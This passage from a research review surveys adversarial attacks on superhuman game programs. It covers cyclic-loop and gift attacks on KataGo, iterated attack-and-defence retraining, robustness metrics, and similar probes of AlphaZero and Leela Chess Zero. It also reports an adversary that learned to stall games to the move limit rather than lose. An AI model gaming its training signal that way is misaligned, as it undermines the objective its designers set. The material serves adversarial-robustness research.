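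Nau remarked that deeper search does not seem to make play worse in chess and checkers. In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982), he found that it often did in a game Judea Pearl had invented for other purposes. Two players take turns cutting a board of random ones and zeros in half and throwing one half away, until the last square decides the winner. Deeper search often did worse even though the evaluator, which counts the ones, becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game. Nau did not find this effect in a closely related game.

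Later work narrowed down when the effect occurs. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) reports that a more suitable model of the evaluator's errors, with real-valued estimates, is enough to remove it. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found that the effect was strongest in games with many moves to choose from, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and an evaluator that gives only a few distinct values.

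Go has many moves to choose from, but its neighbouring positions are usually very similar, and KataGo's value head gives finely graded estimates. The similarity protects a Go program from Nau's effect, which depends on neighbouring positions being largely unrelated. However, it can also let one misjudgement about a loop spread through an entire search tree.

All of this concerns searches that assume best play. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) tests UCT, a search that averages, on artificial two-player games with an adjustable "critical rate", the probability that an alternative to the winning move loses. The games were 50 moves deep, and UCT ran with between 10 and 100,000 visits. At a critical rate of 1, more visits led to worse decisions in every reported setting. At 0.9, the effect depended on the other settings, and at 0.5 it almost vanished.

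The effect can occur even with a perfect evaluator. Deep in the tree, the mix of won and lost positions is almost the same below a winning move as below a losing one. If the search spreads its visits evenly, the averages for the two moves converge and it can no longer tell them apart. The proof forces this even spread with an exploration constant of at least √(N³ / (2 log N)), which is over 200,000 for a search of 10,000 visits. In the experiments, much smaller constants were enough.

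KataGo also averages. Near the last chance to save a loop, nearly every alternative loses, so the critical rate is locally high. But its policy head and small exploration constant keep its visits far from evenly spread, and its decisions in the test positions improved with more search, though slowly. Its failures are therefore not a case of lookahead pathology.

### What the search teaches the network

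The policy head learns to imitate the search, so it picks up the refutations that the search finds. But when the search finds no difference in value between the moves, the policy head learns nothing. As in the toy model, the search then distributes its visits in proportion to the policy head's probabilities. The policy loss is smallest when those probabilities match the shares of visits, so training leaves them unchanged. An attacking move that starts with a probability of 0.01 gets about 1% of the visits, so its training target is also about 0.01.

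The longest searches in Wu's first long training run used 1,000 visits. In the toy model, searches of that size would reach a five-move capture once in every four searches on average if each attacking move had a probability of 0.1, and once in every 4,000 if it had a probability of 0.01. Most of those visits would change little, because KataGo's other replies would still seem safe. The random noise that KataGo adds at the root during training can lead the search to try an unlikely first move, but an attack needs several unlikely moves in a row.

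The value head also doesn't learn to detect the danger if neither side finds the capture in its training games. Self-play removes many errors that a search of the length used in training can expose, but leaves the ones it can't. Searching for longer during a match catches some of these, but an adversary trained against long searches can look for deeper errors.

Boige and colleagues train a value function by looking one move ahead, without tree search. Such a function improves only on the kinds of position in its training data, and they warn that a narrow selection may miss strategically important ones. When they added their value function to the search of MiniZero, an AlphaZero-style program, the program played Othello and 9 by 9 Go better with the same number of visits. A better evaluator can therefore substitute for more search, although these experiments did not involve cyclic groups.

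### Ladders and a position built by hand

Go programs have had trouble with long forced sequences before, including ladders, often the first tactic a beginner learns. In a ladder, the attacker chases the defender's stones diagonally across the board. On each turn, the defender has only one move that might escape, and the attacker has only one that keeps up the threat. After each exchange, the same shape repeats one point further along the diagonal. The stones are captured if the chase reaches the edge of the board. If it reaches another of the defender's stones first, they escape and usually leave the attacker's position badly weakened. A stone on the far side of the board can therefore decide the fight dozens of moves before the chase reaches it.

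Wang and colleagues, drawing on discussions with Wu, report that programs misjudge ladders even with thousands of visits per move. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ELF OpenGo often mishandled them. A ladder is deep but has almost no branches, so in the toy model a visit is more likely to reach the end of a ladder than the end of a loop. That chance depends on how well the policy head has learned to follow the chase. If it assigns 0.9 to each of 40 moves, about one visit in 68 reaches the end, compared with about one in a trillion at 0.5 per move.

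KataGo avoids the problem for ladders by using ordinary code to read them out and giving the network the result as an input. This works because people already knew about the weakness and could write an exact rule for it. Neither was true of cyclic groups when the attack appeared. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can write such code for an unknown flaw, and that it would be too difficult for some known ones.

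The group also built by hand a position that is trivial for people but not for KataGo. Black has several columns of stones, with two empty points between each column and the next. If White plays in one of these gaps, Black must connect the two columns at once; otherwise, Black can connect any pair. Eventually all the columns join, and Black captures a large white group and wins. Yet when KataGo played this position against itself, Black lost 40% of the time.

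Wang and colleagues conjecture that the difficulty is having to play for so long without a mistake. If White made 20 such challenges, a Black player who failed to answer 2.5% of them would lose 40% of games. A person can see that one rule covers every case, so no search is needed, but a search has to deal with the cases one by one. With ten gaps, White can choose the order and the side of each gap in 10! · 2¹⁰ ways, about 3.7 billion. The position would never arise in a real game, so it shows a limit of the method but gives little evidence of how often KataGo loses this way.

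### Proving a result instead of averaging estimates

Some programs can prove whether a group lives. Shih and colleagues study solvers for life-and-death problems, puzzles in which one side must save certain stones and the other must capture them. These solvers also use a neural network to guide the search, but they look for a proof, which the network's estimates can't override. To prove that the stones are safe, a solver needs to find only one successful move on each of the defender's turns, but it must find an answer to every move the attacker could make. A branch counts as proven once the stones would be safe even if the attacker played any number of moves in a row.

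Proving that a group lives requires an answer to every attacking move, which would normally be hopeless on a full board. The solvers reduce the work by using relevance zones. When they find a way for a group to live, they identify the zone of points that the proof depends on. An attacking move outside that zone doesn't affect the proof, so the solver can treat it as a pass. The proof also holds in every other position with the same stones inside the zone, and a newer version of the solver stores these patterns and reuses them.

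The test set was 106 problems from a well-known book by the grandmaster Cho Chikun. An earlier method, which needed a person to mark the area to search, had solved 11. Given five minutes per problem, the first relevance-zone solver solved 68, and the version that reuses patterns solved 83, examining roughly 200,000 positions in that time.

The network that guides these solvers also makes mistakes. In one problem it misjudged the first two moves of the solution, but the search still proved the answer, along with a second answer that the book does not give. In another, the network gave a probability of 0.13 to the move that eventually solved the problem and 0.24 to another move, and the older solver spent about 300,000 visits on the other move before it finished. A bad estimate slows such a solver down but can't produce a false proof, whereas KataGo's search includes the bad estimate directly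 in its average.

That reliability takes time, and 23 of the 106 problems remained unsolved after five minutes. The network still misjudges rare patterns. The problems also state in advance which stones are at stake. In a real game, a program would first have to detect that a group might be in danger, and KataGo's network rates the loop as safe until just before the capture.

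## Can KataGo be retrained so that the attacks fail?

Extra search corrects only some of the network's mistakes about loops, so retraining the network is the more direct remedy. David Wu, KataGo's developer, has been adding positions with loops to its training since December 2022. The researchers behind the attacks went further and had KataGo play nearly a fifth of its training games against an adversary. Each retrained network could beat the attacks it was trained against, but newly trained adversaries could still beat it.

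### Starting games from loops

In Wu's method, positional adversarial training, KataGo starts about 14% of its self-play games from positions Wu has collected that ordinary games rarely reach. The method had already worked on the Flying Dagger, a difficult opening pattern that early versions of KataGo misplayed. Tseng and colleagues report that, beginning in December 2022, KataGo started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic adversary's play. As players online found other loops that KataGo misjudged, Wu added those too, which raised the share.

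Ordinary self-play games rarely include the capture of a loop of stones. If a game starts with the loop already half surrounded, the capture is only a few moves away, so the search can find it. The value head then learns from the results that such groups can die.

The training worked well against the original adversary, which had won every game against KataGo's 2022 network playing without search. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, reports that the May 2023 network, also playing without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) against the same adversary.

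Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary, this time against the retrained network. After another 1,155 GPU-days, about half as much as its original training took, it won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network with 4,096 visits. It also won 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits, which is consistent with a true win rate between 7% and 33%. It still captured loops, but now built them at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

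### Attack and repair

By December 2023, KataGo had received more than three times as much training on loops. Tseng and colleagues trained two adversaries against that month's network. They called one the continuous adversary because they kept replacing its opponent with KataGo's latest network as training went on. It started from the adversary that had beaten the May network, and it won 65% of games at 4,096 visits.

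The team started the gift adversary from an early version of the original adversary, from before it relied on loops, hoping to find a different attack. The gift adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits with a trick that doesn't involve loops.

The researchers told Wu about both attacks, and in February 2024 he added positions from them to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the continuous adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games. The continuous adversary's win rate fell faster than the original adversary's, which took several hundred million training steps to fall after Wu first added loops to the training.

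The team then trained the big adversary, named for its large, oblong loops, against the May 2024 network. The adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

| KataGo network | Adversary | Additional training (GPU-days) | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Fine-tuned original | 1,155 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 1,098 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 1,697 | 512 | 91% |
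| May 2024 | Big | 293 | 4,096 | 75% |

Like the continuous adversary, the big adversary started from the program that had beaten the May 2023 network, which had already had more than 3,000 GPU-days of training. The small amount of further training it needed therefore does not show that KataGo was becoming easier to beat. Tseng and colleagues guess that the continuous adversary took longer because it trained against a long series of opponents and happened to settle on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

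At 65,536 visits, the big adversary also won 35% of games against the older December network. The continuous adversary, which had trained against that network, won 27%. So this weakness was already there in December, and the February repairs did not remove it.

The training seems to have helped somewhat. The continuous adversary builds almost the same shape inside the loop every time, and the researchers suspect that KataGo's training left the adversary fewer ways to win. At 4,096 visits, none of these adversaries matched the original adversary's 97% win rate against the 2022 network.

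### The gift attack

The gift attack exploits the rule that no move may recreate an earlier arrangement of stones. In its simplest form it takes place on three points in a row, beside a group of the adversary's that has only one eye. The adversary is X and KataGo is O:

```
Before      Gift        Capture     Recapture
. O .       O O .       . . X       . O .
```

KataGo has one stone on the middle point and adds a second next to it. The adversary captures both by playing on the third point. KataGo can't take that stone back immediately, because doing so would leave one KataGo stone on the middle point, exactly as before the gift, and the rules forbid repeating a position. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary uses its next turn to make a second eye, which permanently saves a group that would otherwise have died.

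Some versions of the rule forbid repeating a position only if the same player is to move. Under those versions KataGo could recapture, because it was KataGo's turn before the gift and would be the adversary's turn after the recapture. KataGo would still gain nothing from the exchange.

*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes a typical game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones as a sacrifice at move 206, when this was harmless, and then repeated the offer several times. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, which meant that one more sacrifice there would save the adversary's whole group. KataGo made that sacrifice at move 344 and another on the left side at move 366, and lost by 10.5 points.

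KataGo's network has an input that marks moves the repetition rule forbids. But the forbidden recapture comes two moves after the gift, so the input does not yet mark it when KataGo decides to make the gift. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu reports that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when he changes the repetition rule. The exact version of the rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. Similar shapes also come up fairly often in real games, where the stones are played in a different order and the gift is harmless. Wu's best guess is that the network has learned to treat the shape as harmless everywhere.

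Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudge the same positions. Yet the gift adversary won no games against the 2022 network, even when that network used only four visits. An attack therefore works only if the network has a weakness and the adversary can steer that particular opponent into it.

Partway through its training, the gift adversary also began using long ko fights to drag out games. At one point, 59% of its training games reached the limit of 900 moves, where the computer scored the board as it stood. The researchers worried that it would learn to stall in positions it would lose if the game continued. They made an unfinished game count as worse than any ordinary loss, and the stalling stopped.

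### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Each of Wu's repairs targeted a few known attacks and used a tiny share of KataGo's training games. Tseng and colleagues tested whether more intensive training of this kind would leave no attacks to find. They started with the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the network against a frozen copy of the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against a frozen copy of the improved network.

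In the defence half of each round, the network played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. The training data include both sides' moves from a self-play game but only the network's own moves from a game against the adversary. The adversary's games therefore supplied

18 / (18 + 2 · 82) ≈ 10%

of the data. In trial runs, a share of 20% or more often made the network much weaker at ordinary Go, and with 5% or less it learned to resist the attack more slowly.

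| Round | Defence (GPU-days) | Attack (GPU-days) | The new adversary's group inside the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | Small and alive; the loop itself has an eye |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | Very large |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | Small, at the edge of the adversary's own territory |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | As in round 4 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | As in round 4 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | Contains one to three kos, usually two or three |
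| 8 | 32 | 308 | Contains one to three kos, usually one |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | A tiny diamond |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

The nine rounds of attack took 18 times as much computing as the nine rounds of defence. With 256 visits, each new network soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary. It also beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because their games were still in its training data. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though its opponent played like a novice.

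The adversary from the ninth and last round still won 59% of games against that round's network at 4,096 visits. It also beat the networks from all eight earlier rounds.

Not all nine attacks in this test were strong. The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the networks they had trained to beat when those networks used 16 or more visits. To save compute, the team also limited each adversary's training time from round 6 onwards, and it doubts that a network learns much from defending against a weak adversary. Stronger adversaries in the middle rounds might have produced a stronger final network.

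The ninth-round network was also weaker than the 2022 network. At 4,096 visits, its estimated rating was 107 points lower, and the 2022 network won 66% of the games between them. The ninth-round network's rating of about 5017 was still far above human level. Some of the drop may be unrelated to the attacks, because the team simplified the training by switching off several features of KataGo's usual self-play.

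To test the ninth-round network against attackers that had never played its predecessors, the team trained two more adversaries. The atari adversary started from the same early version as the gift adversary. It leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning that the opponent can capture them on the next move. It won 81% of games against the ninth-round network at 512 visits. Its entire training took 1,401 GPU-days, less than 5% of the compute used to train the network and all the adversaries it was trained against.

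The atari adversary gets the network to build a loop held together by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones separated by two empty points. It is normally a strong link, because if an attacker plays on one of the points, the owner can connect by playing on the other. At the end of the game, the adversary threatens to cut one of these joints. The network connects, which leaves the loop with only one liberty, and the adversary captures the entire loop on the next move. The network could have saved the loop by capturing one of the adversary's many stones in atari instead.

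The stall adversary started from the finished original adversary and needed only another 211 GPU-days of training. It passes for its first few turns and then goes after a loop. It won 91% of games at 512 visits.

### Why a slightly different loop is new to the network

Human players find the differences between these loops minor. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, thinks that someone who can beat one of the attacks could almost certainly beat them all. In most of them, the group inside the loop has few liberties and cannot escape, so the defender can capture it before the loop runs out of liberties. A person who understands this does not need to relearn it when the group inside is larger or contains a ko.

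In his comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu explains why the network does need to. Fights over loops differ in how large the loop is, whether it has an eye and how big that eye is, how firmly its stones connect, whether the group inside is alive, dead or undecided, how many liberties each group has, whether there are kos, and whether the loop is also racing against a group outside. Because these features can combine, eight of them with three possibilities each would already give 3⁸ = 6,561 kinds of fight.

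Ordinary races to capture are just as varied, and some are difficult even for professionals. But the network learns them because they come up constantly in self-play. Loops are rare in its games, and it does not carry over enough of what it learned from ordinary races. This leaves many flaws, including in positions that people find simple. Training does not push an adversary to find more flaws once it has found one that works, so Wu advises against reading much into the particular loop that each adversary tends to use.

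Matches between adversaries and networks they had not trained against fit this account. The ninth-round adversary won 66% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. Wu and the research team had retrained their networks separately and with different methods, yet both networks still had a similar weakness. The continuous adversary, which had trained against the December network, won only 5% of games against the ninth-round network. So training on some loops protects a network against some others, but not all.

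### Does search correct what retraining missed?

Retraining might only need to make the network roughly right about most loops, because search could then correct the remaining errors. Tseng and colleagues' measure of "inference-compute robustness" shows whether this happens. It tracks how quickly a program's win rate against a given attacker rises with more search. A program's overall robustness is its slowest rate of improvement against any attacker.

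The results vary greatly. The last column of the table shows how many Elo points KataGo gains each time its visits double, calculated from the change in win rate.

| Adversary | KataGo network | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 | KataGo's gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | Ninth round | 91% | 5% | | about 300 points |
| Atari | Ninth round | 81% | 4% | | about 270 |
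| Continuous | December 2023 | | 65% | 27% | about 70 |
| Big | May 2024 | | 75% | 56% | about 40 |
| Ninth-round | Ninth round | | 59% | 42% | about 30 |

For comparison, according to an estimate on the website of KataGo's public training run, doubling the program's speed is worth about 150 to 250 rating points in ordinary play. The ratings on the site come from games with several hundred visits per move, and the benefit probably shrinks in longer searches. But Tseng and colleagues also found that the retrained networks needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat copies of themselves that used a fixed amount of search.

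Search quickly defeats the stall and atari adversaries, and the gift adversary's win rate also drops sharply above 1,024 visits. Search helps much less against the other three. The 2022 network gained about 41 points per doubling against the original adversary, but over a higher range of visits. There is no sign that retraining made search more effective against the best attacks.

The amount of search that the adversaries faced in training doesn't explain the difference. None of the six trained against more than 1,024 visits, but three still win often at 65,536 visits.

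Total training might explain why some adversaries withstand deep search and others don't. Counting inherited training, the three that withstand it had between 3,671 and 7,337 GPU-days, and the three that don't had between 1,401 and 2,434. But most of the big adversary's total came from the program it started from, so the starting point may matter more. All three that withstand deep search descend from programs that could already beat a network using thousands of visits, which may have kept them from turning to tricks that work only against shallow search. However, the stall adversary also started from such a program and doesn't withstand deep search, and six cases are too few to settle the question.

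The depth of the traps probably matters too. The gift is a mistake two or three moves deep, and in the atari adversary's final trap, the network loses its loop on the next move. A search can find both without looking far ahead. In other cyclic attacks, the decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture.

The ninth-round network is vulnerable even when it searches deeply, as the ninth-round adversary wins 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The atari and stall adversaries both stopped improving during training, but this does not show that the network is safe from them, because training sometimes stalls even when a successful attack exists. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a method that worked against deep search. In another run, the team started an adversary from a copy of the 2022 network and trained it against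 that same network, which was known to be vulnerable. The adversary's win rate did not rise in 50 million training steps.

### Two other standards of robustness

Tseng and colleagues also measure robustness by how much computing an attacker needs. A program's training-compute robustness at level p is

the least computing that can train an adversary to win at least a share 1 − p of its games

where the adversary may not use more computing per move than the program does. Experiments can only show that this number is no higher than some figure, because a cheaper attack may exist that nobody has found. Dividing it by the cost of training the program gives a relative version.

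By this standard, retraining made attacks harder, but not by much. The original adversary took about 10% as much computing as training the 2022 network. The big adversary took 9% as much as training the May 2024 network, and won less often. The ninth-round adversary took 26%, partly because its total includes all the earlier rounds. An attacker who already has an older adversary can need much less computing. The big adversary took only 293 additional GPU-days.

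The remaining standard compares the program with people. A program is human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not take over at any point in its games and consistently get a much better result. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person steps in, since the person could not be expected to know where the program would fail. The person must also make the better move on purpose, which rules out beginners who save the loop by playing needless defensive moves.

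None of the retrained networks meets this standard. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur could find the right defence to their attacks almost every time.

People can also carry out some of the attacks. Pelrine studied the adversaries' games and then played against the December 2023 network without a computer's help. He won with the gift attack when KataGo used a single visit, but failed several times at 256 and 512 visits. He could prepare the positions easily, but KataGo did not make the gift. His explanation is that KataGo must rate the gift highly enough to play it, but not search far enough to find what follows. If there are more valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo plays those. Otherwise, its search assumes that the adversary will accept the gift at once, and so finds the danger. The adversary can balance these conditions more precisely than a person can.

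The continuous adversary's attack was the hardest to copy. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win at 512 visits. He finally succeeded with move 277, which threatened to cut off some stones trailing from the loop and also took one of the loop's liberties. KataGo let him capture those stones, perhaps because connecting them would have lost the loop. It still had one turn to save the loop by capturing part of the group inside, but it played elsewhere. *Positional adversarial training* notes that the threat was a valuable and natural move in itself, which may have disguised its purpose. KataGo also went wrong at the critical point when it searched with 4,096 visits.

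The big adversary's attack was much easier. Pelrine used it to beat the December 2023 network, playing at 4,096 visits, on his third attempt. He made the loop large and gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so that KataGo would have to detect the danger early. At move 142 KataGo made an eye for the loop, a slightly odd move that might mean it had detected a threat. But it then let Pelrine surround the loop, and resigned after he captured the loop at move 253.

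### Remedies that nobody has tried on KataGo

Any single known attack is easy to defend against, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover them all. But finding the attacks is slow, and Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for methods that produce them more quickly. One candidate, latent adversarial training, makes small changes to the numbers inside a network until it behaves badly, then trains the network to behave well despite them. This avoids the search for a sequence of legal moves that causes the failure. But nobody knows whether such changes would resemble the errors that real loops cause.

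Another approach is to replace ordinary self-play with PSRO (policy-space response oracles), which keeps a population of different players and repeatedly trains a new one to beat a mixture of the others. This could uncover loop attacks during training instead of after release. But training a new player to beat existing ones is much like training an adversary, so PSRO might need a similar amount of compute.

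Other methods aim directly for a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which reduces a player's regret over moves it did not make, has helped programs beat professional poker players. DeepMind's program DeepNash learned an approximate equilibrium in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces whose tree of possible games is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's, so the size of Go is not an obvious barrier. However, an approximate equilibrium can still contain flaws, and researchers would need to test a strong program trained this way with the same kind of attack.

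The victim could also keep learning while it is under attack. A program that learned from its losses, or recognised an opponent repeating the same trick, would be harder to exploit. This might protect a program that people can reach only through an online service. It would protect KataGo less, because an attacker can download a copy, stop it from learning and practise against it in private.

### KataGo's networks since 2024

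The May 2024 network was not KataGo's strongest even when it appeared, because the project began releasing a larger and stronger type of network that same month. Tseng and colleagues chose the smaller type because the larger one would have required changes to their modified version of the program.

KataGo has undergone much bigger changes since then, according to the update log of its training run. A still larger network, trained with help from the company ZhiziGo, arrived in April 2026. The first official version of KataGo to support transformers followed in July. According to the log, transformers are stronger and more efficient than all the earlier models. The main training run began switching to them in late August, though in September the developers thought that training problems were still holding them back. By mid-November, volunteers had contributed more than 106 million training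 games, and a transformer was the strongest network with a reliable rating. Going by its name, that network was trained on about 6.5 billion positions, roughly 50% more than the May 2024 network.

The log contains nothing about loops. The research team's own transformer was vulnerable to them, so switching to transformers is unlikely to fix the weakness by itself. But that transformer never trained on Wu's collection of special positions, and KataGo's new transformers probably did, since the training run had included loops for more than three years. No published test shows how well a transformer trained on those positions handles loops.

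Some recent statements suggest that the weakness persists, but they don't identify a current network that has it. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited interview, lists circular groups among Go programs' remaining weaknesses. In August 2026 Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by pretending to play badly, even when they give the program nine stones. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, he explained that researchers had used very weak programs to beat strong ones and that people had then learned to do the same. His explanation closely matches the original cyclic attack and Pelrine's games from 2023.

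Nobody appears to have published an attempt to train a new adversary against the networks of 2025 and 2026. Until someone does, those networks' success against older attacks is weak evidence of how safe they are. The May 2024 network also stopped the attacks that Wu had added to its training, but it lost most of its games to the next adversary.

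## Do other programs that search with a learned evaluator have the same weakness?

The cyclic attack also works on several Go programs besides KataGo, but they all have much the same design. To test other programs, some researchers have trained opponents to beat a particular one, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. Others have only looked for positions that a program misjudges. This is weaker evidence that an opponent could exploit the program in play, because the program may still choose a good move in such a position, and the opponent may be unable to reach it.

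### A trained opponent for AlphaZero

At about the same time as the attack on KataGo, Timbers, Bard and colleagues trained an opponent to beat a replica of AlphaZero at Go, in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022). As in the KataGo attack, they froze the victim, and the attacker's search used the victim's policy head to predict its replies. The attacker trained first against a victim with one visit per move, then 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. The paper reports that the attacker won around 90% of games. Wang and colleagues, reading the paper's graph, give its win rate as 90% against the victim without search and 65% against the victim with 800 visits. If the attacker played both colours equally often, a 65% win rate means the victim's exploitability is at least 0.15.

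Gradually increasing the victim's search made a large difference. Without the increase, the attacker won only about 20% of games at 800 visits. That is no evidence of exploitability, since perfect play would win half. Timbers and colleagues also attacked a second version, whose value head had learned from the program's own estimates 25 moves later instead of from final results. This version beat the first in about 77% of games but lost 40% of its games against its own attacker. They conclude that the stronger of two programs can be the more exploitable. The comparison is weak, because neither attacker won half its games and the later training showed how much such attackers had missed.

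The method of Timbers and colleagues differs from victim-play, which Wang and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues also included older versions of the victim in their curriculum, and attacked again after blocking the first weakness. The method of Timbers and colleagues also works in games with hidden cards, where it calculates the probability of each possible hand given how the victim has played, and samples hands using those probabilities.

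The replica's strength is uncertain. Its makers told Wang and colleagues that they had trained it exactly as DeepMind trained the original. Wang and colleagues compared it with humans through older programs of known strength. Its estimated rating with 800 visits was 3174 (roughly the world's top 300), 3419 (about the top 100) or 3813 (just below the best human's 3845), depending on which program they started from. Another comparison, through AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, puts it slightly above him, but relies on results from games with two hours per player also holding at one second per move. Wang and colleagues conclude that the replica was at least as strong as a top-200 professional and possibly superhuman. KataGo, by contrast, lost most of its games at settings where its superhuman strength is much clearer.

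Nobody has published how the attacker beat AlphaZero. In the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, one reader argued that two teams had found distinct exploits in different programs, which would be strong evidence that AlphaZero's whole approach is vulnerable. Another replied that the two exploits might be the same, since the paper on the AlphaZero attack doesn't describe the one it used. That paper also reports no games between the attacker and weaker players, so it is unclear whether the attacker exploited a specific flaw or simply played well.

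### Adding stones that should not matter

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) searched for single positions that mislead Go programs. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones inside a player's territory, where an extra stone makes almost no difference. They used KataGo with 800 visits as the judge. An added stone counted as meaningless if the judge's estimate of the chance of winning was within 10 percentage points of its estimate after a pass. The attack succeeded on a game if the added stones made the program switch from a sound move to one that lost at least 50 points in at least one position.

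With two stones and no search, the attack succeeded in 92% of 99 games against KataGo and in 96% or 97% against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI. Lan and colleagues also let KataGo search in 19 of the games. Two stones misled it in every game at 25 visits and in 68% at 50. One stone misled it in 79% at 25 visits but only 21% at 50. They report no success rates for longer searches, and KataGo's estimated rating is not yet superhuman at 50 visits. There were also about 600,000 altered positions to try in each game, so the attack could succeed in most games even if very few of those positions misled the program.

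The mistakes were often obvious to people. Three amateurs checked 100 examples and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They recognised every bad move that the networks made without search, but only 70% of those made with search, because search tends to avoid the clearest blunders.

Lan and colleagues traced many of the errors to the network's reliance on the most recent move, since the added stones appear in its inputs as the latest moves. Averaging the policy head's output over two orderings of the same moves cut the attack's success rate without search from 84% to 58% for one added stone, and from 100% to 89% for two.

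An opponent could not carry out this attack in a real game. The same player must be on move before and after the change, so the program itself would have to waste a turn by passing or playing a pointless stone, and no opponent can force it to do that. Wang and colleagues add that the altered history is unrealistic, since it implies that KataGo chose a seemingly poor move the turn before. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way to steer a program into these positions, but they found similar errors in NoGo, a game on a Go board in which captures are illegal. Ten of 20 games contained a position where the network, playing without search, made a mistake that a much weaker program could identify.

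### Contradictory evaluations in chess

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is a superhuman chess program that searches the same way as KataGo. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested it without knowing the correct evaluation of any position, by comparing the values it gave to pairs of positions that must be equal in value. For example, if a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the value of the game. Rotating the board also makes no difference if there are no pawns and nobody can castle. When the program gives the two positions very different values, at least one of those values must be wrong.

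One check compared Leela's evaluation of a position with its evaluation after the move it recommended. Evaluations range from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win), and the table shows how often the two differed by more than a given amount in 400,000 positions from master games.

| Visits | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
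| 400 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 0.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

Search therefore removes most of these contradictions. Fluri and colleagues still call the improvement slow, because eight times as much search, from 400 to 3,200 visits, reduced the failures only three- to sevenfold. Some of the remaining errors are serious. In one master game, Leela recommended a rook move at 400 visits that let White force mate, and its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to zero after the move.

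These positions came from ordinary games, so the table gives little evidence about an opponent who looks for errors that survive search. Fluri and colleagues partly addressed this with a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered artificial positions without pawns and kept those where the evaluations of a board and its rotated copy differed most. At 1,600 visits, random sampling had found differences above 0.5 in 0.05% of such positions, while the algorithm found them in 0.2% to 0.5%. However, the test did not require an opponent to reach these positions by playing a game.

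Stockfish, another top chess program, assumes best play by both sides instead of averaging over lines as Leela does. It can evaluate positions with either a small neural network or handwritten rules. Fluri and colleagues set both versions to match Leela's strength at 400 visits. After a recommended move, the evaluation changed by more than 0.5 in 1.1% of positions with the neural network and 0.2% with the handwritten rules. The handwritten version needed about 4.1 million positions per search to reach that strength, compared with 81,000 for the network, so the extra search, rather than a more consistent evaluator, could account for its lower rate. Since both versions made these errors, they require neither a learned evaluator nor averaging.

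Nobody appears to have published a trained adversary that beats a top chess program in full games. Wang and colleagues list other games as a direction for future work, so the lack of a result may only mean that few people have tried. Several features of chess could make the attack harder:

- A Go adversary can play badly for most of the game and recover everything with one large capture. Bad play in chess costs pieces, which leaves fewer with which to set a trap, and the opponent may give checkmate first.
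- Traps are common in ordinary chess, as Ramanujan and colleagues found, so a chess program should meet many in training, whereas endangered loops are rare in Go.
- Many chess traps work through checks and captures, which leave the defender few replies and are natural moves for a policy head to suggest. The moves that surround a loop look harmless one by one.
- A chess program that makes a mistake can often still draw.

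### Search in a card game

Legends of Code and Magic is a card game designed for AI competitions, in which each player builds a deck and then plays without seeing the opponent's hand. Its champion program, ByteRL, chooses moves directly from a neural network without search. Other researchers had already trained an opponent that beat ByteRL in about 90% of games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (Rubin, 2026) repeated that attack and then tried it on a program that searches.

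Rubin's program considers plans for its whole turn and samples possible hands and decks for the opponent. For each sample, it plays out one reply and scores the result with its value head. It then chooses the plan with the best average score. Under the competition's time limit, it won 51.35% of 10,000 battles against ByteRL, while the same network without search won 26.8%.

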